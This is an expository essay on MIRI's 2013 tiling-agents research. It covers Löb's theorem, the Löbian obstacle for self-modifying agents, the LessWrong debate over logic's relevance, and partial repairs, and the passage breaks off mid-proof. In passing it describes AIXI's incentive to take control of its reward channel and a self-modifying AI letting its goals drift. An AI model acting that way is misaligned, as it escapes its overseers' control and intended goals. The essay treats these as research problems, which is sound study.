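# Can mathematical logic help with the computational problems of AI alignment?

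## What is in dispute, and what logic is needed to follow it?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Mathematical logic studies proofs, including which statements follow from a given set of axioms and which cannot be proved from them. In June 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, released a draft paper that applied logic to an alignment problem. If an AI can rewrite its own program or build a successor, on what grounds could it accept that the new version will reason correctly and keep the old goals? The paper treated this as a question about formal proof, and readers soon began to argue over whether such theorems could be relevant to any machine with limited computing power.

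Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did the research, with help from Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at two MIRI workshops. Their announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes the subject as "tiling" agents, whose decision rule approves building very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most direct way of writing such a rule runs into a difficulty from Löb's theorem, a result about self-reference. The paper offers technical ways around this difficulty, which its abstract calls partial. Most of the long discussion under the announcement was about whether logic is a sensible model of future AI at all, but one short exchange was about computation.

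A defender of the research called logic the best available approach with a chance of producing something usable without "more computational power than a matryoshka brain", a hypothetical computer built in nested shells around a star. A critic found this odd because the paper invoked the axiom of choice, which in the critic's view made it non-constructive and so "about as uncomputable as possible". The critic asked how logic would then help with computational concerns. One reply pointed out that the non-constructive argument was about probabilities and filled only section 4.3, while the formal theories that the paper labels T-n and TK involved nothing non-constructive. Another reply said that making the probabilistic result constructive was, the writer believed, one of the project's goals. Somebody also expressed impatience with people who think that the axiom of choice makes a theorem useless.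 The critic denied ever claiming this and said that proofs using the axiom have their uses but do not meet the criterion of computational feasibility.

Three different complaints are mixed up in this dispute. A proof may show that something exists without giving a method for finding it. There may be no algorithm that can compute it. Or an algorithm may exist but take too long to be usable. Readers need some logic to tell which complaint applies to which result.

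### Proofs as numbers

A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe zero, the successor operation S (so that S0 is one and SS0 is two), addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The most important rule below is *modus ponens*, which derives B from A and "A → B". A program can check a proof by comparing each sentence with the axioms and the earlier sentences, but finding a proof can take insight. T ⊢ φ means that the theory T has a proof of the sentence φ.

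PA's sentences are only about whole numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some of them can express facts about proofs. We can give each symbol a digit, say 1 for "0", 2 for "S" and 3 for "=", so that the sentence 0 = S0 has the number 1321. A proof is a longer string of symbols, so it has a number too, and "p is the number of a proof of the sentence with number n" is a relation between two numbers. A program can check this relation, and PA's language can define any relation that a program can check. If n is the number of a sentence φ, putting "there is a number p such that" in front of the relation gives a very long but ordinary sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when φ has a proof. Logicians write this sentence as □φ.

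Almost everything that follows uses only three properties of the box, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because T can repeat, as a calculation, the check that a given proof is correct. D2 expresses that a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ combine, by *modus ponens*, into a proof of ψ. D1 is a fact about T that mathematicians establish from outside, whereas D3 requires T itself to prove the corresponding implication. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), which describes a proof in the proof-checking software Isabelle, notes that D3 does not follow from D1, although the two look similar. Proving D3 requires carrying out, within the theory, the argument that every true sentence of a certain simple form has a proof.

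This is laborious, and Gödel gave only a sketch, promising the details in a later paper. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) recounts that he never published them, that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays supplied the first full proof in a monograph, and that Martin Löb later gave their conditions the compact form above. Even now, few textbooks justify the conditions in detail. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) takes the conditions as necessary for a formula to express provability, but acknowledges that Michael Detlefsen has argued against this. Nothing below depends on this philosophical dispute, since the usual □ for PA satisfies all three conditions.

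One more tool is necessary, the diagonal lemma. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that

T ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝),

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the number of ψ. In effect ψ attributes the property F to itself. This sounds like a trick with the word "this", but arithmetic has no such word, and the construction does without it. Let sub(n) be the number of the sentence that results when one takes the formula with number n and puts the numeral for n in place of its variable. The formula F(sub(x)) has some number of its own; call it d. Put d in for x. The sentence that results is F(sub(d)), and by the definition of sub, sub(d) is the number of that very sentence. Programmers use the same device to write programs that print their own source code. The lemma is entirely constructive, because anyone who has F in hand can write ψ out.

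### Löb's theorem and its proof

A person who believes that PA's axioms are true will also believe that whatever PA proves is true. In arithmetic the belief becomes a list of sentences, one for every φ:

□φ → φ.

This list is the soundness schema. It looks harmless, and one might expect PA to prove every sentence on it. Löb's theorem is that it does not, unless PA is inconsistent:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

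So a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or refuted. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture holds" only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

The proof starts from a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then φ", which the diagonal lemma provides. Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then:

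1. T ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ Ψ → (□Ψ → φ), which is one half of line 1.
3. T ⊢ □(Ψ → (□Ψ → φ)), by D1 applied to line 2.
4. T ⊢ □Ψ → □(□Ψ → φ), by D2.
5. T ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ), by D2 once more.
6. T ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ, by D3.
7. T ⊢ □Ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. T ⊢ □Ψ → φ, from line 7 and the assumption.
9. T ⊢ Ψ, because line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1.
10. T ⊢ □Ψ, by D1 applied to line 9.
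11. T ⊢ φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The assumption is first used at line 8. Before that, T has shown only that a proof of Ψ would yield a proof of φ, which holds for any φ, including false ones. The assumption lets T replace "φ is provable" with φ, so T proves that if Ψ is provable, then φ. Ψ is equivalent to that statement, so T proves Ψ and therefore φ. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) states the theorem for any theory that represents every computable function, together with any predicate that obeys the derivability conditions. A reasoner therefore can't avoid the theorem by replacing PA with a stronger theory of the same kind.

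The argument is also constructive and uses nothing like the axiom of choice, which matters for the 2013 dispute. Given a proof of □φ → φ, a program could follow the eleven lines and write out a proof of φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. It states that a consistent theory T which contains PA, and whose axioms a program can list, does not prove its own consistency. Consistency means that T does not prove a contradiction, which can be written as ¬□(0 = S0), the formula that *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* gives as a reasonable choice. Suppose T did prove ¬□(0 = S0). Since an implication with a false antecedent holds automatically, T would also prove □(0 = S0) → 0 = S0. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = S0. But T also proves that zero is not one, so T would be inconsistent. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) derives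 the theorem in the same way, as a corollary. However, "T is consistent" can be written in several ways, and according to *A note on derivability conditions* (2019), Löb's conditions do not suffice for the version in which Gödel originally stated his theorem.

When φ is a contradiction, Ψ is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then 0 = S0", which amounts to "Ψ is not provable". This is Gödel's sentence, and T cannot prove it if T is consistent. Another sentence, H, is equivalent to "H is provable", and there is no intuitive reason for it to be true or false. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that Löb's theorem settles the question. T proves □H → H, which is half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem T also proves H.

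There is a stronger form that later results depend on. T can carry out the reasoning behind Löb's theorem internally, and so it proves the single sentence

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

*Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) calls this Löb's axiom and derives from it, by contraposition, a formalised second incompleteness theorem: T itself proves that if T is consistent, then T does not prove its own consistency.

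Löb's theorem gives no reason to doubt the soundness schema. If PA's axioms are true of the numbers, every sentence of the schema is also true, and a mathematician may add the whole schema to PA as new axioms. The enlarged theory has more proofs than PA, so it has a new provability formula, and it cannot prove the soundness schema for that formula. Assurance about a theory has to come from outside it. The Löbian obstacle is the resulting problem for an agent that acts only on what it can prove and whose successor uses the same theory, since the agent cannot accept the successor's proofs wholesale.

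### Four grades of result

The critic's word "uncomputable" and the defenders' word "constructive" are too coarse to describe the later research. A scale with four grades describes it more precisely.

The lowest grade is *existence only*, where a proof establishes that an object exists but gives no method for finding it. Such proofs usually rely on the axiom of choice, under which any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each. Sets of whole numbers don't require the axiom, because the rule "take the smallest member" always works. But a set of real numbers may have no smallest member, and no one has a rule that works for all such sets. The mathematician Schechter describes accepting the axiom as a convention by which mathematicians allow themselves to use a hypothetical choice function in proofs, even when they can give neither an example of one nor an algorithm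 for it.

The grade describes what a proof provides, and the object may turn out to be easier to compute than its first proof suggests. In the board game Hex, a short proof by contradiction shows that the first player can always win, but it doesn't supply a single winning move. Since the board is finite, a program could find the moves by search, given enough time. People who write proofs for computers are used to this distinction. When Huỳnh (2021), in *axiom of choice vilified*, asked users of the proof-checking software Lean why the axiom has a bad name, Eric Wieser replied that the label "noncomputable" attracts far more hostility than an appeal to choice alone. The label blocks computation, while an appeal to choice "just feels untidy" to people who know a proof without it.

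The next category is *limit-computable*, which means that an algorithm may revise its answer but eventually settles on the right one, without signalling that it has settled. For example, to determine whether a given sentence has a proof in PA, a program can start with the answer "no", generate all PA proofs one after another, and change to "yes" if it finds a proof of the sentence. Its answer changes at most once and is eventually correct. However long the program has run, someone who sees "no" cannot tell whether that answer is final. No other program removes this difficulty in general, because provability in PA is undecidable (assuming PA is consistent).

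A result is *computable* if an algorithm gives the right answer and stops. Perfect chess is an example, which the announcement of the tiling paper also uses. A program could in principle find the best move in any position by working back from every possible final position. Anyone who understands the rules can write this program, but no computer could finish running it.

*Feasible* results need only resources that could be available. Theorists usually take this to mean polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Checking a formal proof is feasible because the work grows modestly with the proof's length. This definition also includes algorithms that are useless in practice because the exponent is too large, so the following sections note where someone has actually run a program. Moving from computable to feasible results often changes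 the problem. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was designed to play very strong chess, not perfect chess.

On this scale, the critic was right to grade section 4.3 as existence only, if the thread describes it accurately. But the critic went too far in concluding that its object was about as uncomputable as possible, because the lack of an algorithm in a proof is only weak evidence that none exists. The correction did not fully answer the critic either. T-n and TK involve nothing non-constructive, which suggests that they are computable, meaning that a program can handle them in principle. The critic had asked about feasibility, and the announcement conceded that its authors had no good treatment of agents with bounded resources. Each result in the later sections gets one of these four grades.

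### Three uses of the word "reflection"

The literature uses "reflection" for at least three things, and the exchange of 2013 touched all of them.

Logicians call the soundness schema a reflection principle. Reflection in this sense is a set of sentences, and Löb's theorem determines exactly which of them a theory can prove.

The *probabilistic* reflection principle, the subject of section 4.3, replaces proof with degrees of belief. It requires a probability assignment to describe its own values accurately, to within an arbitrarily small error. For instance, if it gives a sentence probability 0.7, it should give probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71. The principle does not require sentences with high probability to be true, so it is not a direct translation of the soundness schema.

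Finally, AI researchers use "reflection" to mean an agent's reasoning about its own future behaviour or about a successor. The research proposal *seeking collaborators* gives "reflective consistency" as another name for the tiling problem. By its definition, a set of properties tiles if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change those properties. The proposal also describes the problem more broadly as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. In a purely logical setting, according to the LessWrong entry *tiling agents*, trust means a formal proof that whatever later agents conclude will be true, so the question leads back to the soundness schema. An agent that works with probabilities would need a different account of trust, and accurate knowledge of its own probabilities may or may not provide one. A commenter who had read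 an early draft of the paper pointed to this gap, complaining that it was unclear what the probability functions of section 4.3 were supposed to correspond to in an AI and its descendant.

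## Why would logic help to make AI safe?

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky concedes that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work, and that first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists" in which PA is written, describes most environments outside a computer chip poorly. He and others in the discussion still defended the use of logic. They argued that proofs might stop errors from accumulating over a long series of self-modifications, that researchers should solve a problem for unlimited computing power before they try to solve it for real machines, and that logic is the most expressive formal language anyone has for reasoning about reasoning. Critics objected to all three arguments. Mathematics can settle only some of their objections, because the others are disagreements about how people will build AI.

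### Do errors accumulate?

Suppose that an AI rewrites itself many times, and that each rewrite has a small chance p of a catastrophic mistake, such as damage to the code that represents its goals. If the risks are independent, the AI gets through n rewrites safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. If p is one in a million, the AI has a chance of about e⁻¹, or 37%, of getting through a million rewrites safely. Yudkowsky had a billion successive modifications in mind, and keeping the total risk below 1% over that many would require a risk of about one in a hundred billion per rewrite.

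Theorems are different because if the axioms are true and the rules of proof preserve truth, every theorem is true, however many the AI proves. The probability that at least one theorem is false is therefore at most the probability that some axiom is false. If that probability is 1% at the start, it is still 1% after a billion proofs. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid any significant risk that arises anew with each modification, but denied that he was seeking a feeling of absolute safety. He proposed something like proof only for certain kinds of modification, at some stages of an AI's development. He expected these changes, at least at first, to take place inside a chip, where events are almost deterministic.

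Chips do make errors. One commenter observed that even a deterministic theorem prover on current hardware would fail far more often than once in 10¹⁰⁰ runs, a figure from the discussion. Yudkowsky suggested starting from the low failure rates of single transistors and proving that the whole program still works if any one instruction goes wrong. Failure would then require at least two faults. If two particular faults are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, both occur with a probability of one in a trillion. The hardware can still fail, but designers can calculate how this risk affects the whole system.

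A graduate student in machine learning thought that statistics could give equally strong guarantees, and mentioned tests that bound the probability of a failure at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky replied that for optimisation problems in general this would take about 10¹⁰⁰ trials. The student answered that far fewer samples are enough to show, with that much confidence, that two averages differ by at most 0.01. Both were right, because they were talking about different quantities. By a standard inequality, about 1.2 million independent trials are enough to estimate a failure rate to within 0.01, with a chance of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that the estimate is further off. But a failure rate of just under 1% would be disastrous over a billion steps. Establishing a tiny failure rate with fewer trials requires knowing something about the structure of the problem. The student replied that a problem with enough structure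 for proofs should also have structure that statistical methods can use. Yudkowsky said that he would accept a sufficiently low risk from any source, provided that the assumptions behind the statistics were true.

Another commenter pointed out that the risk doesn't have to be tiny at every step if it shrinks fast enough. Risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to 0.0111…, and the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate risks, so it stays below 2% however many steps there are. Somebody asked how the risks could fall if they were independent, but independent risks can differ in size. It is harder to explain why they would fall. By the tenth step the risk in this example is 10⁻¹¹, and the sceptic found it implausible that humans or lesser AIs would solve enough problems for the AI between steps. A much slower decline would still help. If the risks are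 independent and the risk at step k is 0.01/k, the total risk over a billion steps is about 19%, although failure is certain in the long run because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The thread's only support for a decline is an analogy with the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and now grows fairly reliably.

The graduate student also proposed a more general tool, the martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Benja Fallenstein, who had worked on the Löbian obstacle, spelled out what this could mean for an AI. Let Xₜ measure the AI's quality after t modifications, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it can't recover. Suppose that, given everything known at step t, the expected value of Xₜ₊₁ is at least Xₜ. (Strictly, this makes the process a submartingale.) Then the AI has a chance of at least X₀ of never failing:

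1. Applying the condition n times gives E[Xₙ] ≥ X₀.
2. Since Xₙ is at most 1, and is 0 if the AI has failed by step n, P(no failure by step n) ≥ E[Xₙ] ≥ X₀.

The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for an endless series of modifications. An AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never failing, even if every modification involves some luck.

Fallenstein suspected that this only restated the problem, and one can prove that it does. For any AI, let Xₜ be the probability, given what is known at step t, that it will never fail. At each step, the expected value of the next probability equals the current one, so X satisfies the condition, and X₀ is the chance of never failing. A measure that satisfies the condition and starts high therefore exists exactly when the AI is already likely to be safe. The condition also rules out a constant risk from the beginning. Since X cannot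 exceed 1, the chance of failure at the next step and the total future risk are both at most 1 − Xₜ.

The student accepted that martingales might only rephrase the problem but thought a good rephrasing could guide a design. For instance, an AI might take a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much. To apply this rule, designers would need a measure they can calculate and a reason to trust its expected values. Yudkowsky could not see where the initial statistical guarantee would come from, since a change of context can invalidate a test. The student replied that some statistical tests do not require independent samples from a fixed distribution, but did not give a method for self-modifying AI.

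*MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015) describes a 2002 experiment that illustrates Yudkowsky's worry. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation had left out radio waves. A proof from axioms that left out radio waves would have missed it too, because those axioms would have been false of the real board. Proof stops errors from accumulating between the axioms and the conclusion, but it doesn't protect against axioms that describe the world incorrectly.

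The importance of the whole argument also depends on how often an AI would modify itself. A risk of one in a million per step adds up to only 0.1% over a thousand steps. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician and the most persistent critic in the thread, asked why an AI would need billions of modifications when humans don't. Someone replied that the first general AI will be imperfect, like all software, and that once it is smarter than its programmers it will have to make the improvements itself. Nick Beckstead, another critic, suggested that humanity has already gone through an enormous number of genetic and cultural modifications successfully. The reply was that many people of earlier ages would find modern humans monstrous, so these changes did not preserve their values. These arguments are all informal, and nobody in 2013 had data on AI systems that rewrote themselves.

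### Should the unbounded problem come first?

Yudkowsky's second defence was an analogy with chess. Someone who cannot explain how to play perfect chess even with infinite computing power is confused about the rules or about what a chess program has to compute, and has no hope of building a practical one. Being able to explain this would still leave them very far from building Deep Blue. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not be certain self-modifying AI was analogous.

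*Unbounded analysis*, a later essay about this method, recounts the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that a person was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. By the essay's account, Claude Shannon's 1950 paper contained the idea that Poe lacked, which is that a program can search the tree of all legal continuations. The tree is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon then turned to practical shortcuts, such as searching only part of the tree and judging the positions reached by counting the pieces. In 1997 Deep Blue won a match against Garry Kasparov, after further discoveries such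 as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move.

Part of this argument is true. Any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an infinitely large one, so a problem with no unbounded solution has no practical solution either. But Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that people who can't yet describe an unbounded solution are not ready to look for a practical one. That is a claim about how research succeeds, and engineers sometimes build things that work before anyone has the theory. *MIRI's Approach* concedes that the developers of neural networks could probably have got quite far without understanding probability theory, but argues that they would have had a harder time designing highly reliable algorithms. This makes the chess analogy more relevant to safety than to capability, since trial and error can produce a strong system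 without giving anyone good reason to trust it.

The same essay describes a task that nobody knew how to program even with unlimited resources. A computer the size of Jupiter, with robotic factories, has the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. The best available theory of an agent with unlimited computing power was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises a reward signal. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its environment. It discards those that conflict with its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI can maximise a score but not an amount of diamond, because it only uses its hypotheses to predict what it will observe and cannot look inside them to count the carbon atoms.

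AIXI also shows that "unbounded" covers two of the grades in the previous section. Perfect chess is computable, but AIXI is not, because it would have to determine which of its infinitely many candidate programs never produce an output. Limiting the programs' length and running time gives a version that is computable but far too slow to use. *Unbounded analysis* allows for both cases, since its definition includes programs that no ordinary computer could run, however large. The critic who complained about uncomputable results was therefore objecting to something the method allows by design.

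Yudkowsky valued AIXI largely because Hutter's exact definition made it possible to state its faults. AIXI models the world as something separate from itself, so it cannot represent the possibility that an anvil dropped on its hardware would end its thinking. It has an incentive to take control of the channel that delivers its reward. It can have preferences only about what it senses, not about the world itself. Yudkowsky hoped that the tiling paper would be useful in the same way, and said that listing five key properties its agents lacked would be significant progress. There is some evidence that theory of this kind influenced practical researchers. According to *MIRI's Approach*, the founders of the AI company DeepMind named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which belongs to the same theory, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. They took its completion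 as a sign that the field understood the problem, and did not try to build AIXI.

Nobody can run an unbounded program, so mistakes can go unnoticed. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of a philosopher who writes a formal-looking paper about the "ideal goodness" of chess moves without specifying how to compute it. A theorist can also simplify away the real difficulty. An agent that exactly simulates its successor could easily decide whether to approve it, but it would have to be larger than the successor, so it could approve only weaker machines. In the essay, the agent must therefore approve a successor on the basis of general facts, without predicting each of its actions. The obvious way to model this is with an agent that searches for proofs about its successor, which is how logic entered the problem. *Unbounded analysis* acknowledges that the logical setting may have introduced difficulties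 that would not affect agents reasoning with probabilities.

Sinick's main objection was that a model chosen so early would probably turn out to be irrelevant. There might be about 10¹⁰ possible designs for AI, all about equally likely as far as anyone could tell, so safety research on one of them would have a tiny chance of being useful. One could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions, and the safety problems would be quite different. His best guess was that the first general AI would consist of many interacting specialised modules, as he thought the human mind does. He preferred to rule out designs by experiment. The engineers who built the first bridges faced trillions of combinations of materials and features, but once they found that one material was too weak for any bridge, they could rule out a vast number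 of combinations at once. General relativity was one of the few successful theories he knew of that people had created without much experiment.

Yudkowsky replied that research is unlike guessing a password, where every attempt except one is worthless. Every new computer program is unique, yet programmers keep reusing the same ideas. Sinick's reasoning would also imply that sixty years of AI research had achieved nothing, which Yudkowsky considered absurd. He would even welcome a paper on how one economy could build another while keeping the prices of certain basic goods fixed, because it would offer a new angle on preserving goals. *MIRI's Approach* makes the strongest version of this claim, that solutions to problems chosen in this way will help with later AI systems regardless of their architecture. It compares them with probability theory, which is useful in AI although no one builds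 a perfect probabilistic reasoner. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because probability theory is already known to have succeeded and the essay does not count the formal theories that proved useless.

The share of designs to which a result would apply matters more than the number 10¹⁰, and neither side estimated that share. Part of the answer is known for Löb's theorem, because replacing PA with another theory of the same kind does not avoid it. It is much less clear whether an AI would choose its actions by proving theorems at all, and Sinick doubted that it would. He was also willing to wait, since he saw strong evidence that general AI would not arrive within twenty years and expected safety research to be easier once the form of such AI was clearer. A defender replied that the research should start early because it can take a long time and adding people may not speed it up much.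 According to *Unbounded analysis*, researchers worked on the tiling problem only on paper for roughly nine years before anyone tried to code a toy model of it.

### Is logic the right language?

A complexity theorist commenting on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gave the most modest argument for logic. He would have been somewhat surprised if an AI often proved interesting statements in the ordinary course of thinking. But he knew of no language nearly as expressive as logic, so he thought it natural for formal work on thinking to start there. A logical sentence can be about all programs or all proofs, including proofs of sentences about proofs. Similarly, Yudkowsky chose first-order logic because it came with ready-made tools for self-reference, such as Gödel's numbering of sentences.

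Sinick pointed out that humans reason without mathematical logic. A defender said that we have to understand reasoning to build something that reasons, or we won't know what we are getting. Sinick thought this was false in general, since people can make a window shade without knowing how it blocks light and still be confident that it will. That is a good counterexample to the general principle, but anyone can test a window shade completely by hanging it up. The case for logic concerns failures too rare or too harmful to find by testing, so this reply depends on the argument about accumulating errors.

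The graduate student in machine learning objected to logic in particular. He expected that a workable theory of probability for reasoners with limited computing power would behave "locally rather than globally", and that this would avoid most of the problems of self-reference. He called this a vague intuition, but researchers can make it precise and test it as a mathematical conjecture. The complexity theorist agreed that probabilities weaken the impossibility results, but said there was still no proof that any probabilistic agent could do what the logical one couldn't.

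The same student thought that most of MIRI's problems were prerequisites for any sort of AI, so other researchers would solve them along the way. Beckstead argued that evolution had produced humans who are not hindered by Löb's theorem, and that ordinary AI development would probably produce AI that is not hindered by it either. The results would then either never be necessary or turn up in the normal course of research. The complexity theorist found it very likely that the results were either necessary for any AI or useless for any AI, but he still saw a point in the research. People might build a powerful AI without any good theory of its behaviour, and a theory would then help them to predict what it would do. He compared this with deep neural networks, which someone could in principle develop by experiment without knowing what a proof or a probability is, although knowing about both would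 help to explain how the networks behave. Fallenstein added that "necessary or useless" is a poor guide to policy, because the combined claim can be very likely even if the results are almost certainly useless. It is better to ask how likely the results are to be useless and, assuming they are not useless, how likely they are to be necessary.

MIRI later chose its problems with this objection in mind. *MIRI's Approach* restricts the research to problems that ordinary work on AI capabilities is unlikely to address, and that humans cannot safely leave to a machine. Fallenstein and Wei Dai, another participant, debated whether the Löbian obstacle meets these two conditions. Wei Dai argued that an AI which cannot trust its future self cannot even make simple plans, so anyone who builds a capable AI must already have overcome the difficulty. Publishing the problem might then speed up AI in general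 more than it improved safety. Fallenstein answered that evolution had to solve the planning problem only well enough for human purposes, without the extreme reliability that a long series of self-modifications demands. An AI that solved it only this well might let its goals drift through many rewrites before finding a reliable way to preserve them, and it would then preserve whatever goals it had by then.

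Wei Dai then asked why humans could not build a safe AI without solving the problem and let that AI solve it before designing its successor. Fallenstein gave two reasons. When the AI first becomes able to improve itself, it may be no better at designing AI than the people who made it, so it might need as many years as they would to solve the problem. Until it had a solution, it also could not use mathematical logic in a straightforward way to reason about its successor, which would rule out many of the designs that Fallenstein considered most natural. The first reason is a forecast, but the second depends on the mathematical question of how much of an agent's reasoning the Löbian obstacle blocks.

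## What goes wrong when an agent relies on its own proofs?

Löb's theorem blocks more or less of an agent's reasoning depending on what the agent has to prove before it acts. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's deliberately simple 2013 model, the environment is deterministic, nothing outside can interfere with it, and the agent knows it completely. Every outcome either meets the goal G or doesn't. The agent performs an action b only after it finds a proof, in its formal theory T, that if it performs b, the goal will be met (written b → G). If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which the model assumes is harmless.

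Building another agent is also an action. Suppose an AI controls a reactor and has the goal that the core never overheats. It considers building a child that runs on faster hardware, uses the same theory T and follows the same rule. The parent can't approve the child, even though the child has exactly the same safeguards and anyone who trusts the parent should also trust the child.

### Where the parent's proof breaks off

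By reading the child's program, the parent can prove how the child will behave once it exists. For every action b:

1. T ⊢ if the child performs b, then □(b → G).

In words, the child acts only on proofs. But the parent's rule demands a proof that the goal will be met, and for that it needs, again for every b:

2. T ⊢ if the child performs b, then b → G.

The only difference is the box. To get from line 1 to line 2 without examining each action, the parent has to remove the box in general:

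3. T ⊢ □(b → G) → (b → G).

Line 3 is the soundness schema of T, restricted to sentences about the child's actions. By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance for an action b only if it already proves b → G. The parent can therefore use line 3 only for actions that it could have approved itself. Suppose b would melt the core. If T is sound, it does not prove b → G, so the child will never perform b. Line 3 is then true for b because its first half is false, but T still cannot prove it.

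This is the Löbian obstacle in its original form. An agent could avoid it by simulating its child exactly, but only if the child is the weaker machine. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* studies the opposite case, in which an agent has to approve later versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The obstacle also affects an agent that merely leaves a decision until tomorrow, because it then relies on proofs it has not yet found.

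Loosening the rule can lead the agent to approve disastrous actions. Suppose the agent may perform an action b if b is "acceptable", where b is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. T proves "if b is provably acceptable, then b is acceptable", since this is part of the definition. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that b is acceptable, whatever b is. The agent would therefore approve even melting the core, without any proof that doing so is safe.

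### A weaker theory for every child

Löb's theorem only stops a theory from proving its *own* soundness schema, so a parent can approve a child that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and write □[T₀]φ for the sentence that T₀ proves φ. T₁ has all the axioms of T₀ and also □[T₀]φ → φ for every φ, including the general form in which φ is about an unspecified number. T₂ adds the same schema for T₁. Three generations of reactor controllers could then work as follows:

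- The grandparent uses T₂. It proves that the parent will act only on proofs in T₁. Since T₂ contains the soundness schema for T₁, it concludes that everything the parent does will meet the goal, and builds the parent.
- The parent uses T₁. It proves that the child will act only on proofs in T₀, removes the box with the schema for T₀, and builds the child.
- The child uses T₀. It can operate the reactor, but if it wants to build a child of its own with theory T₀, it lacks the schema. It would have to choose a theory weaker than PA, such as one with only finitely many of PA's axioms.

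The grandparent never had to consider the child separately, because building the child was one of the parent's actions. So trust passes from one generation to the next, but each generation has a weaker theory than the one before.

The hydra game gives an example of this loss. A hydra is a finite tree, and a player cuts off its heads one at a time while it grows new ones by a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, whichever heads she cuts. PA proves this for each particular height of hydra, but it does not prove the single statement that covers all heights. T₁ proves that statement, because it proves that PA has a proof for every height, and the soundness schema lets it conclude that the player wins at every height. A parent could reduce the loss by giving the child this theorem as an extra axiom, since T₁ also proves the soundness schema for T₀ plus any one theorem of T₁. But the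 child still could not find the next theorem of this kind for itself.

The line can also be very long. An agent that starts with the billionth theory in the series has a billion generations ahead of it, and a program can still list the theory's axioms easily, because the number one billion takes only ten digits to write. This would be enough for the billion modifications Yudkowsky had in mind, if designers fix a limit in advance and count every time an agent relies on its own future proofs. No starting point allows an endless line. Logicians can define a theory Tω that contains every theory in the series, but the first child of an agent using Tω would have to use some particular Tₙ, and n more steps would lead to T₀. Extending the numbering to larger infinite ordinals doesn't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

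This repair is computable on the four-grade scale. A program can list the axioms and check the proofs, and an agent that stops searching at some maximum proof length always reaches a decision. The repair is not feasible, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. The next two repairs, the theories called TK and T-n in the 2013 discussion, have the same grade for the same reason.

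### Parametric polymorphism

Benja Fallenstein found a way to use the same theory in every generation. It adds to PA a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, without any axiom that determines which. Call the new theory Tκ. Its additional axioms are, for every sentence φ,

κ > 0 → (□[Tκ]φ → φ⁻),

where φ⁻ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. So if κ is positive, anything that Tκ proves about κ is true of the number one below it. Löb's theorem does not make this inconsistent, because the theory never proves that κ is positive.

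One can show that Tκ is consistent by giving κ a value, and any value works:

1. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold, because their condition "κ > 0" is false.
2. Suppose that all the axioms hold when κ is n. Then every theorem of Tκ is true when κ is n.
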